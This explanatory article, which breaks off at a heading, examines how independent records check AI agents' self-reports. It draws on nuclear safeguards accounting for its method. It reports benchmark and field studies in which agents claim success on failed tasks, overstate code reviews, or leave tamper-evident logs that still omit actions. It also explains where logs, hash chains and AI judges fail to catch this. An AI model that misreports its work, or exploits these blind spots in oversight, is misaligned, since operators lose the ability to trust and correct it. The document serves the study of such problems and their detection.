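# Independent physical measurement as a check on AI agents acting in the world

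## Why an agent's own report is not a measurement

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, machines or people. Companies now let agents buy inventory, keep accounts, drive cars, run laboratory equipment and write medical notes, and much of what the companies know about this work comes from the agents' own reports. Independent measurement means checking those reports against evidence the agent did not produce, such as an inventory count, a bank statement, a sensor reading or footage from a bystander's camera.

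Suppose an agent that does the purchasing for a small shop writes in its log that it ordered 40 cartons of oat milk. This entry is a *self-report*, which is any statement or log about an agent's work written by the agent or the software running it. Agents sometimes claim to have finished tasks that they left undone, but the entry would be weak evidence even from an agent that never did this, because the log would read the same if the order form had timed out or the agent had typed 40 into a field for pallets. There are four other records of the order, each written by a different party.

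| Record | Writer | What it can confirm | Earliest moment it can expose an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The supplier | An order for 40 cartons reached the supplier | When the supplier bills |
| Bank debit | The bank | Money left the account (no quantity) | When the payment clears |
| Delivery note | The carrier | Cartons reached the shop's door | On delivery |
| Shelf count | The person or sensor that counts | Cartons are in the shop now | At the next count |

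The *writer* of a record is the person, organisation or device that produces it. An *independent record* is a measurement or document about the agent's work that the agent neither writes nor can alter. A record can easily lose its independence by accident. If the supplier emails its invoice to an inbox that the agent manages, the agent can delete it. If a clerk counts the shelf and the agent types the number into the stock database, the database entry is a self-report. *Reconciliation* is comparing two separately written records of the same thing and explaining every difference. For example, if the log has 40 cartons and the invoice has 36, a phone call might establish that the supplier was four short.

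Two properties decide how much a given record is worth. *Coverage* is the share of the agent's relevant actions that would appear in it. A bank statement misses whatever the agent buys on store credit. *Check delay* is the time between an action and the moment the record can reveal an error in it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define close relatives of both. Their action coverage rate is

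$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{relevant actions that left at least one field in the record}}{\text{all relevant actions}}$$

and their audit detection latency is the time at which someone could first establish a violation from the record, minus the time of the violation. They apply these measures to any audit record, the agent's own included, so the rate is coverage in the present sense only when another party writes the record. They also add a measure of how many of the needed fields survive, because a log can contain every action and almost nothing about each. The bank debit has that weakness: it covers the purchase and omits the quantity.

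The formula's denominator is a problem because someone has to know how many relevant actions there were. If that number comes from the agent's log, a purchase the agent never logged is missing from the count, and coverage can still be 100 percent.

### Counts, documents and the direction of a comparison

The shelf count is a physical measurement, an observation of the state of the world that doesn't rely on what anyone has written about how it got that way. The invoice, the debit and the delivery note are other parties' accounts of a transaction. The owner can't learn from a count who moved the cartons or whether ten of them were there last week, or from an invoice whether anything arrived. But the owner can check them against each other. If there were 12 cartons on Monday, 40 were delivered and 9 were sold, 43 should be left. If the count is 41, the difference could come from theft, breakage,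 an unrecorded sale or a miscount. Instruments also fail, so an independent record can be wrong.

An owner can check an agent's log against invoices in two ways. Looking for an invoice behind each log entry tests whether the recorded events happened, and looking for a log entry behind each invoice tests whether the agent recorded every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) calls these properties *occurrence* and *completeness*, terms it takes from the auditing standard ISA 315. Occurrence is easier to test because the log lists what to look up. But an agent that buys and logs 40 cartons, then buys another 25 without logging them, still passes the occurrence test.

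### Two histories, one log

Can anyone test completeness from the agent's log alone? Zhao and colleagues prove that the answer is no. Their example is a firm whose document agent emails files to outsiders, and which states that "a person approves every external email". They first narrow this to something checkable: every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March 2026 must fall within a permission, or grant, that names the recipient and the file and that a signed-in person approved beforehand. Three writers hold the evidence. The agent keeps its log, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs the deliveries. (The authors constructed these records for teaching and ran no agent.)

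A rule for checking the claim can return "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". They call a rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The agent and the team that runs it may leave an action out of their records, but they never record an action that did not happen.
- Independent writers, such as the gateway, are outside that party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them. The agent and its team cannot alter or forge those records.
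- When an independent writer logs an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A record described as complete holds every event of its kind in the period.

Suppose the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and logs both. In a different history it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is the same in both histories, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". The same argument applies to any log on which the claim looks true, because the agent could have committed one more violation without logging it. A sound rule that uses only the agent's own records can therefore never return "supported".

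Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. In the worked case, the gateway logged the delivery of one email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat interface had logged a user's confirmation, but the authorization server's log, complete for the period, holds no grant that covers the email. The claim is false in every history that fits those records, whatever other records are missing. This conclusion depends on the server's log being complete. For another email, the firm had lost the log for the relevant hour in a storage migration, so the verdict is "undecidable" because the lost log may have held a grant. Similarly, if the shop's owner can trace one $620 bank debit to the agent, that shows the agent broke its $500 spending limit. To show that it never did, the owner needs records in which any purchase over $500 would have had to appear.

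The assumption that the agent never invents entries favors the agent. Dropping it does not make the log better evidence, because more histories could then have produced the same log. It does weaken refutation slightly, since the agent's own entry no longer proves that the action took place. The assumption that independent writers are accurate is more worrying, because a gateway that drops or garbles entries can make a verdict wrong in either direction. Even with an accurate gateway, support also requires something like a gateway that no email can bypass, as Zhao and colleagues note.

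The proof requires soundness in every possible history and sets aside sampling and materiality, which real audits use, so a practical auditor might object that this standard is too strict. An owner who has compared the log with the bank statement every month for a year and found no discrepancies has a decent reason to believe next week's log, but that reason comes from the bank statements. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) extends the same reasoning from agents' logs to records of institutional decisions, where no check confined to the record can distinguish a true record from a false one of the same form.

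### What signatures and hash chains protect

Vendors often offer signed, tamper-evident logs as audit trails, and these logs help reveal later edits. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, $\text{prev}_i = H(e_{i-1})$. Anyone who later edits entry 5 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 6. Correcting that copy changes the hash of entry 6, which then no longer matches the copy in entry 7, and so on to the end of the log. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the entries.

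Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built such a logger in *Agent Flight Recorder* and attacked their own 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry was linked to it. Committing batches of entries to a joint hash exposed those changes too, and publishing the hashes on a public blockchain also exposed a rival version of the log. The full system detected every attack they tried, but they list completeness as an "explicit non-goal". An action that bypasses the recorder is never logged, so it breaks no link in the chain.

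In the email example, omitting *c* changes no entry, so the chain and the signatures verify in both histories. Zhao and colleagues include such a case, in which a signed, chained log verifies and lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. Even the gateway does not show who sent the fourth, since a person may have used the same account.

Numbering the events in a log can reveal some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed logging design for systems of several agents, separate witness programs number every event on a channel in sequence, so a missing event leaves a visible gap, like a missing page in a numbered receipt book. This does not protect channels that the witnesses do not watch. Nian and colleagues point out that a signature added later cannot certify that nobody changed the record before it was signed.

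### The Hearsay experiment

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on coding agents. The record of such an agent's run is written by its *harness*, the program that calls tools for the model. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a widely available coding assistant, and made aider falsify that record as it ran. In 14 of the 28 runs, the harness left out the model's first reply. In the other 14, it appended a paragraph the model never wrote, stating that the failing test and the whole test suite now passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs.

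Meanwhile, a process outside the harness kept a ledger of every request to the model, every reply, every program started and every file changed. The researchers looked in the record for each ledger item, which exposed the 14 omissions, and in the ledger for each recorded item, which exposed the 14 inventions. Neither check found a discrepancy in 28 untouched aider records.

The 28-to-0 result is less dramatic than it sounds, and Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test. The researchers planted the falsehoods, so the result doesn't measure how often agents or harnesses misreport. The harness also computes its chain over whatever it writes, so the chain was almost certain to verify. The harder tests provide stronger evidence. In 84 runs with another vendor's model, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84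 clean records. In a further set of 115 altered records in five formats, it exposed 109. The false-alarm rate in that set is less clear because it depends on which exemptions are applied. Under the exemptions named in advance, 37 of the 115 clean originals triggered a report. Only one did after the researchers added more exemptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records.

They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified release, the record was missing tool calls. Those records all look orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had the ledger.

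Careful reading does not make up for the lack of an independent record. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 percent of 115 records that each contained one careful alteration, and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the unaltered originals. A human panel flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 percent of the altered records, but also 42 percent of the originals. Operators mostly have only the agent's own records to read. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

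In a further experiment, the one closest to physical measurement, the researchers made a harness change the output of a failing test to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger. The ledger therefore recorded the false output as part of the traffic with the model. But it also separately logged the exit code, the number a program gives the operating system when it finishes, which here differed between pass and fail. The exit code revealed the tampering in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to hide, and indicated none in the 14 control runs.

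Outside a sandbox, someone else has to keep the second record of what the agent did. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's call sign a receipt for it and publish the receipt, encrypted, in a public log. The receipt is a cryptographic version of a supplier's invoice and has the same gaps. A log operator can return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten will still verify. An agent leaves no receipt when it acts through services outside the scheme, and Figuera reports that no service has adopted it.

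Records of messages are limited too, because they can show that something was said but not that it is true. As Dai and colleagues put it, "a witness to the saying is not a witness to the said". If the supplier's website reports that it has confirmed an order for 40 cartons, an accurate ledger will record that message exactly, even if the shelf is empty.

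## Software agents and robots compared with the results they left behind

Researchers test whether agents do the work they report by giving them tasks in an environment whose final state a separate program can read, then comparing that state with the agents' claims. A *false success* occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the measured state shows that it did not. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database holds no refund.

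### False success in two office benchmarks

AppWorld is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, in which agents handle email, payments, shopping and music for a simulated person. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" into a database field. Test programs then inspect the apps' databases for the changes the task required. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared these verdicts with the test results for published runs of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. Agents had written a verdict in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8 percent) the verdict was "success".

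This figure covers only part of the benchmark. Advani left out runs that ended without a verdict, as well as two of the four agent designs, because those designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome. The models are also old now.

The same study also covers newer models, using data from tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed because the final state did not match what the task called for. These agents do not fill in a status field, so Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting a phrase like "has been processed" as a claim of success and "I cannot" as an admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes (35.6 percent of failures), 753 admitted failures and 361 unclear cases. A human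 check of 200 labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them. False successes ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

False success made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the shop tasks, but only 3 percent in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result. Advani treats the customer's check as a hypothesis for the lower share, since the telecom tasks differ in other ways and contain only 15 false successes.

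### Converting a rate among failures into a rate among tasks

Neither 75.8 nor 35.6 percent is the chance that an agent's next task will end in a false claim, because both figures leave out the tasks that went well. The conversion needs the failure rate:

$$\frac{\text{false successes}}{\text{all runs}} = \frac{\text{false successes}}{\text{failures}} \times \frac{\text{failures}}{\text{all runs}}$$

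For tau2-bench this gives

$$\frac{616}{1{,}730} \times \frac{1{,}730}{9{,}876} = 0.356 \times 0.175 = 0.062,$$

or about one run in 16. An operator who has just read a claim of success needs a slightly different number, the share of such claims that are false. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, that share is 616 / (616 + 8,146), or 7.0 percent.

In AppWorld, the two agent designs that Advani kept claimed success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71 percent) were false. The share of failures that agents reported as successes was about twice as high in AppWorld as in tau2-bench. The share of success claims that were false was ten times as high, mostly because the AppWorld agents failed far more often.

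The conversion also works in reverse. Suppose a vendor advertises that only 1 percent of its agent's tasks end in false success. If the agent fails 2 percent of its tasks, it reports half of its failures as successes.

### Why AI judges missed false success

Many operators have a second language model read the agent's transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 tau2-bench runs. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1.

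The highest score was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when the researcher removed the agent's closing message. With the message left in, it scored only 0.58. Supplying the full task specification, including the expected actions, gave 0.63, so missing task information was not the main problem. The judges took confident wording as evidence of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Advani's false successes are by definition failures with a confident ending, so they were hard for these judges to catch.

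A much simpler program did better. Advani trained statistical classifiers on counts of words and word pairs, using runs already labeled as real or false successes. On tasks absent from the training data, one classifier reached 0.83. Reviewers with time to inspect 10 percent of runs would find 72 percent of the false successes by following this detector, compared with 13 percent by following the best judge. Half of the runs the detector flags are false alarms. Detectors trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, averaged below 0.70, although 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting recovered much of the loss for the simplest detector. Someone has to check the true state of many runs to label them, so the detector reduces the need for independent measurement but doesn't remove it.

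Advani reports an even wider gap on AppWorld, 0.54 for the best judge against 0.95 for the detector, but this comparison is much weaker. All the test runs there were failures, and the score measured how well a method separated failures the agent had admitted from those it had not. Reading the status field would be enough to separate the two groups perfectly, while a judge that correctly called every run a failure would score about 0.5.

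### Overclaims and underclaims by robot agents

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a simulated two-armed robot. Each of nine combinations of model and harness had three attempts at each of 25 tasks, such as hanging a mug on a rack or stacking three bowls. The agent writes code that moves the robot, looks at camera images, and can end the attempt by claiming success or failure. A hidden verifier then reads the outcome from the simulator and never reveals its verdict to the agent. In 21 tasks it checks the final position of the objects, and in the other four it checks whether a required event occurred.

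An *overclaim* is a claim of success on a failed attempt, and an *underclaim* is a claim of failure on a successful one. Each row below covers 75 attempts.

| Model and harness | Correct claim | Overclaim | Underclaim | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 68 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 50 | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42 | 11 | 1 | 21 |
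| Qwen 3.8 Max, reference harness | 23 | 6 | 0 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, reference harness | 18 | 19 | 0 | 38 |
| Grok 4.6, reference harness | 15 | 5 | 0 | 55 |
| Kimi K3, reference harness | 13 | 7 | 0 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reference harness | 12 | 9 | 0 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reference harness | 4 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

GPT-6 Astra failed 20 attempts and overclaimed on 3 of them (15 percent). Claude Opus 5 overclaimed on 13 of 38 failures (34 percent) in the reference harness and on 11 of 41 (27 percent) in Claude Code. Across all nine combinations there were 74 overclaims and 2 underclaims. One underclaim was among GPT-6 Astra's 55 successes, and the other was among Claude Opus 5's 34 successes in Claude Code.

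Missing verdicts make Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 look better than they should. Sonnet 5 overclaimed only once, but it gave no verdict in 70 attempts, 69 of which hit a budget limit. In both harnesses, Opus 5 overclaimed on 48 percent of the failures for which it gave a verdict.

The instructions did not include the tolerances, so some overclaims could be disagreements about how close is close enough. A can that stops slightly too far from its target may look fine on camera and still fail. In six failed attempts, the objects met the conditions that Lyu and colleagues tracked, and only the gripper's final state was wrong.

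*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) reported far higher rates of overclaiming in similar agents. Its 30 tasks include finding a fake coin with a balance and inserting a graphics card, and an independent scorer checks the outcome. GPT-6 Astra claimed completion in 70.9 percent of its failed episodes, compared with 15 percent in CodeActionBench, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 82.1 percent. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and in the form of the agent's report. An agent in CodeActionBench fills in a true-or-false field when it stops, whereas an agent in RUIBench declares completion or gives up. I would guess that the form of the report affects the rate, but nobody has tested this by changing only the form. Either way, a rate of overclaiming describes a model in a particular setup.

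A fresh judge shown the final camera frames could see many of the RUIBench failures. Advani's judges, by contrast, saw only the agent's account.

Verification is easier in simulation than in a warehouse because the simulator already holds every object's exact position, so the verifier has nothing to measure. Bai and colleagues' agents had to work from images and noisy depth readings, and their vision software detected 93 percent of the objects in 100 annotated frames, with position errors of 0.5 to 0.7 cm. A real-world verifier with similar equipment would sometimes miss an object and fail an agent that had completed its task.

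### Finishing a task and knowing that it is finished

An agent can also do the job and fail to notice. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, built a test called VIGIL to score the two abilities separately. They ran 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding an object, switching on a lamp or stating whether a door is open. The agent sees only a first-person camera view, gets no signal that an action worked, and must end with a report. Each episode gets two scores:

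- $W = 1$ if the final state of the house meets the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- $B = 1$ if $W = 1$ and the agent also ends with a report that matches that state, and 0 otherwise.

The average of $W - B$ over episodes is the share in which the agent reached the goal without correctly reporting it. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4 and 39.9 percent of episodes, but Doubao's $B$ was 37.1 percent and InternVL's was 17.4 percent. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never made a report, mostly because it kept walking around until it ran out of steps.

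Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, by contrast made 650 false claims of success in 1,000 episodes, yet its $W - B$ gap was only 4.1 points. It reached the goal in only 252 episodes, which left little room for a gap, and the gap does not include false claims about unfinished tasks. A small gap is therefore not evidence of reliable reporting unless false claims are counted too.

The format of a model's report can also distort $B$. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored 94.4 percent on $W$ and zero on $B$ in the tasks that ask for an object's state, because it answered "success" or "fail" where the scoring rule required "on", "off", "open" or "closed".

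Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, but not whether the task was done. Gemini 3.1 Pro's $B$ rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its $B$ rose by only 0.9 points because it more often ran out of steps without reporting. The feedback on individual movements did not help it detect when it had finished.

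### What coding agents say about their work

Researchers have mostly compared coding agents' reports with records of the session. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files for tasks such as security audits. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the model through a tool call. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. Of those runs, the agent claimed a complete review in 409, didn't mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. Explicit overclaims made up 53 percent of incomplete reviews and 36 percent of all reviews. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

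These figures are accurate only if the tool records are complete. If a harness lost tool calls, as SWE-agent did in the Hearsay experiment, a truthful claim would look like an overclaim.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real sessions from public software projects. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the session's records contradicted or did not support. To see what such claims look like, the researchers separately classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. In 235 of them (69 percent) the agent had overstated its success, in one of three ways:

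- **Completeness (110 claims).** One agent reported "All changes are in place" after updating a form component, while other controls on the same page still used the old text inputs.
- **Conditions (71 claims).** Another raised a default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page still asked for 100.
- **Intermediate results taken as proof (56 claims).** A plugin passed a 19-millisecond test against a mock client, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.

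In the remaining claims, agents misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Most of these agents had done real work, and some had passing tests. In one case, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it had pushed the code to the wrong repository.

The 69 percent describes errors that users noticed and agents conceded, so subtler kinds are probably underrepresented. The 37 percent is not limited to such errors, but Yang and colleagues could not restore the original software environments, so they would have missed any false report whose errors did not show in the records.

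The same limit applies to their detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the session's records. It caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60 percent when given a one-line request. The detector did much better than Advani's judges, with a newer model and the narrower question of whether the records support a particular claim. But people wrote the answer key by reading those same records, so the result is little evidence of how well the detector catches errors that can only be found by checking the running software.

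A much smaller study, *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026), did look at the code itself. Lei and Lei checked ten announced fixes on their own multi-agent platform, and four failed the check in the named file. The code for two of the four was in another file, and the code for a third was in a directory outside the search. They could not reproduce their negative result for the fourth. They never ran the code, and they list the announcing account as operated by the human author. The study illustrates how a fix claim can point to the wrong place, but it can't be used to estimate a general error rate.

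### False claims and honest errors

None of these rates measures lying, since an agent may believe its false claim. The distinction affects the remedy, because better tools for checking work help a mistaken agent more than one that misstates what it knows.

There is good evidence that agents are often mistaken. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They replayed each run up to the agent's first complete solution, scored that solution with the benchmark's official evaluator, and compared the score with the result of the agent's own check. The agents almost always checked their work, but their checks caught only 61 percent of the wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed the agents' checks, 52 percent were correct. An agent that reported success after passing its own check would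 therefore be wrong about half the time, even though it reported the result of that check accurately.

Agents also sometimes understate their progress. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had agents on tau2-bench label their progress in every message to the customer, and determined the correct label by replaying the conversation in a fresh environment. Five of the deployed models did worst in the middle of a task. Between 82 and 90 percent of their readable wrong labels there named a stage they had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early. After the researchers removed formatting that their parser rejected, GPT-6 Astra was right at all 726 checkpoints in the middle of a task but at only 48 percent of 135 checkpoints after completion. All its wrong labels after completion understated its progress. Some of these errors may come from the word "completed",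 which an agent could reasonably avoid after handing an unsolved problem to a human.

The file reviews are harder to excuse because the agent's own context contained tool results that contradicted its claim to have read every file. Smyth and colleagues still define overclaiming without reference to intent, and VIGIL doesn't settle the question of intent either. In VIGIL, between 65 and 88 percent of false success reports, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Chen and colleagues note that the agent may have misjudged the scene or may have reported success just to end the episode.

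## How nuclear plants compare their books with the material on site

Outside a simulator, someone has to measure the stock, and every measurement has some error, so two records of the same stock will usually disagree even when both are kept honestly. Nuclear plants have unusually detailed methods for deciding how much disagreement to accept, because a few kilograms of missing plutonium could end up in a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants under agreements with governments, and its inspectors check the operators' books against their own measurements.

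### Balance areas and the physical inventory

Operators divide a plant into *material balance areas*. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines these as areas where it is possible to determine how much nuclear material is in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, how much is inside. Staff take these measurements at *key measurement points*, such as inlets, outlets and stores.

THORP, a plant at Sellafield in northwest England, dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. It had separate balance areas for fuel storage, for cutting and dissolving the fuel, for chemical separation and for each finished powder. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), a paper from the operator's group of companies, describes how staff kept a running book total for each area. At least every six months, they shut the plant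 down and measured what was there.

The comparison uses one equation:

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing inventory}$$

MUF stands for *material unaccounted for*. The first three terms give the stock expected from the books, and the last is the stock that staff measured. The shop with the oat milk had a MUF of 12 + 40 − 9 − 41 = 2 cartons. A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain.

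For fuel assemblies and other items that stay whole, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero, and any other value points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. For liquids and powders, it expects some MUF. Staff calculate the plutonium in a tank by weighing the contents and multiplying the mass by the concentration measured in a sample, and both measurements have errors. Some material also sticks to pipes and filters or leaves in waste that is hard to measure. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a whole balance ranges from 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant to 25 percent at a waste store.

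A MUF of exactly zero at every inventory would be a bad sign in such a plant. An operator who calculates the waste as receipts minus product, instead of measuring it, will get zero even if someone has taken material.

### Inspectors who measure for themselves

A balance that contains only the operator's figures is a self-report. If someone removes 10 kg of plutonium and records an extra 10 kg as discarded waste, the material unaccounted for (MUF) doesn't change. The IAEA calls this "diversion into D", where D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspectors'.

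Inspectors therefore start with the documents and then measure. They compare the accounts with operating records and shipping papers, and independently calculate how much material should be present. When the operator takes its physical inventory, they also count, weigh and sample items. They test the operator's equipment too, for example by having the operator's staff measure reference samples supplied by the IAEA. At THORP, the IAEA and Euratom, its European Union counterpart, were continuously present and had their own instruments.

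Measuring everything would take too long, so inspectors choose items at random. If 5 of 100 drums are false, the chance that a random sample of $n$ drums includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{95}{n} \Big/ \binom{100}{n}$$

A sample of 20 drums gives a 68 percent chance of finding a false drum, and it takes 37 drums to pass 90 percent. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognize a false drum when they measure one. If a thief empties a few drums, the defects are obvious, but a sample may miss them. If the thief instead takes a little from every drum, any sample will include altered drums, but the shortage in each may be too small for the inspectors' instruments to detect.

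### How measurement errors combine

The standard deviation, σ, describes the typical size of an error. When the errors in the four terms of the balance are independent, their squares add:

$$\sigma_{\text{MUF}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{opening}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{receipts}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{shipments}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{closing}}^2$$

All the signs are positive, because subtracting the shipments does not subtract the uncertainty about them.

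The errors in each term are either *random*, changing from one measurement to the next, or *systematic*, shifting every measurement the same way, as a badly calibrated scale does. For example, a hypothetical plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg.

- **Random error.** If each batch has a random error of 0.5 percent, or 0.1 kg, some readings will be high and others low. The error in the yearly total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, to 0.1 × √400 = 2 kg.
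- **Systematic error.** If the scale's calibration is uncertain by 0.2 percent, or 0.04 kg per batch, nothing offsets it. Over 400 batches it comes to 0.04 × 400 = 16 kg.

For a single batch the random error is the larger of the two, but over the year the systematic error is eight times as large. Together they give the receipts a standard deviation of √(2² + 16²), or 16.1 kg. Suppose the shipments, which staff measure on other equipment, have the same uncertainty, and each inventory is uncertain by 5 kg. Then

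$$\sigma_{\text{MUF}} = \sqrt{260 + 260 + 25 + 25} \approx 24 \text{ kg},$$

which is 0.3 percent of the year's plutonium. This imaginary plant measures well. The IAEA's reference value for plutonium reprocessing, which dates from the 1970s, is 1 percent, or 80 kg here.

If the same scale weighed both receipts and shipments, most of its systematic error would cancel when one total was subtracted from the other. A reprocessing plant can rarely do this, because plutonium arrives inside used fuel and leaves as a powder.

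### Where to set the alarm

The *tolerance* is the difference between two records that people put down to measurement error and do not investigate. In a balance, its upper limit is the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 1.645σ, or 39 kg, and the errors follow a normal distribution, a plant that has lost nothing will still have a MUF above the threshold in 5 percent of balances, and each of these will raise a false alarm.

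A real loss moves the whole distribution upward by the amount lost. For 95 percent of it to lie above the threshold, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645σ:

$$\text{loss} = (1.645 + 1.645) \times 24 \text{ kg} \approx 79 \text{ kg}$$

The IAEA's *significant quantity* of plutonium, the approximate amount for which it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb, is 8 kg. The loss that this balance would reliably expose is nearly ten times as large. A stricter limit on false alarms makes the gap wider:

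| False alarms when nothing is missing | Alarm threshold | Loss caught with 95% probability | Chance that an 8 kg loss raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39 kg | 79 kg | 9.5% |
| 1% | 56 kg | 95 kg | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 72 kg (3σ) | 111 kg | 0.4% |

The IAEA generally keeps the false-alarm rate low, at 1 percent for example, because inspectors have to investigate every alarm. If the plant lowered the threshold enough to catch an 8 kg loss 95 percent of the time, it would raise an alarm whenever the MUF was above −32 kg, which would happen in nine out of ten years when nothing was missing. Only better measurement solves the problem, and σ would have to fall to 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of the year's plutonium. Shops that count stock and engineers who compare sensor readings with a model's predictions face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed problems.

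### What more frequent balances can and cannot fix

An operator that continuously updates its inventory data can close a balance every month, a practice the IAEA calls *near real time accountancy*. In the imaginary plant, one month's balance covers 667 kg of receipts and has a standard deviation of about 7.4 kg, most of it from the two inventories. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the plant would have a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of 24 kg within weeks.

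Part of this improvement comes from running more tests. Twelve tests a year, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, give a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm, if the months are treated as independent. Holding the yearly false alarm rate to 5 percent raises the detectable loss to about 31 kg, still much better than 79 kg.

Slow losses are harder to detect. A thief who takes 79 kg in equal monthly portions removes 6.6 kg a month, less than the standard deviation of a single monthly balance. Adding up the twelve balances doesn't help. Each month's closing inventory is the next month's opening inventory, so the two cancel and the sum is just the yearly balance, which has a standard deviation of 24 kg.

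Averaging the monthly balances reduces the random error, because high months offset low ones. But if a scale reads 0.2 percent high all year, averaging doesn't reduce that error at all. In this example, removing every random and inventory error would lower the smallest detectable yearly loss only from 79 to 74 kg.

The usual remedy for measurement bias is to measure a standard of known content and correct for the difference. The correction is uncertain, and the IAEA calls the bias that remains *residual bias*. Recalibrating every month against a fresh standard would help more than weighing every batch twice on the same scale, because the calibration errors would vary from month to month and partly cancel.

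### The leak at THORP

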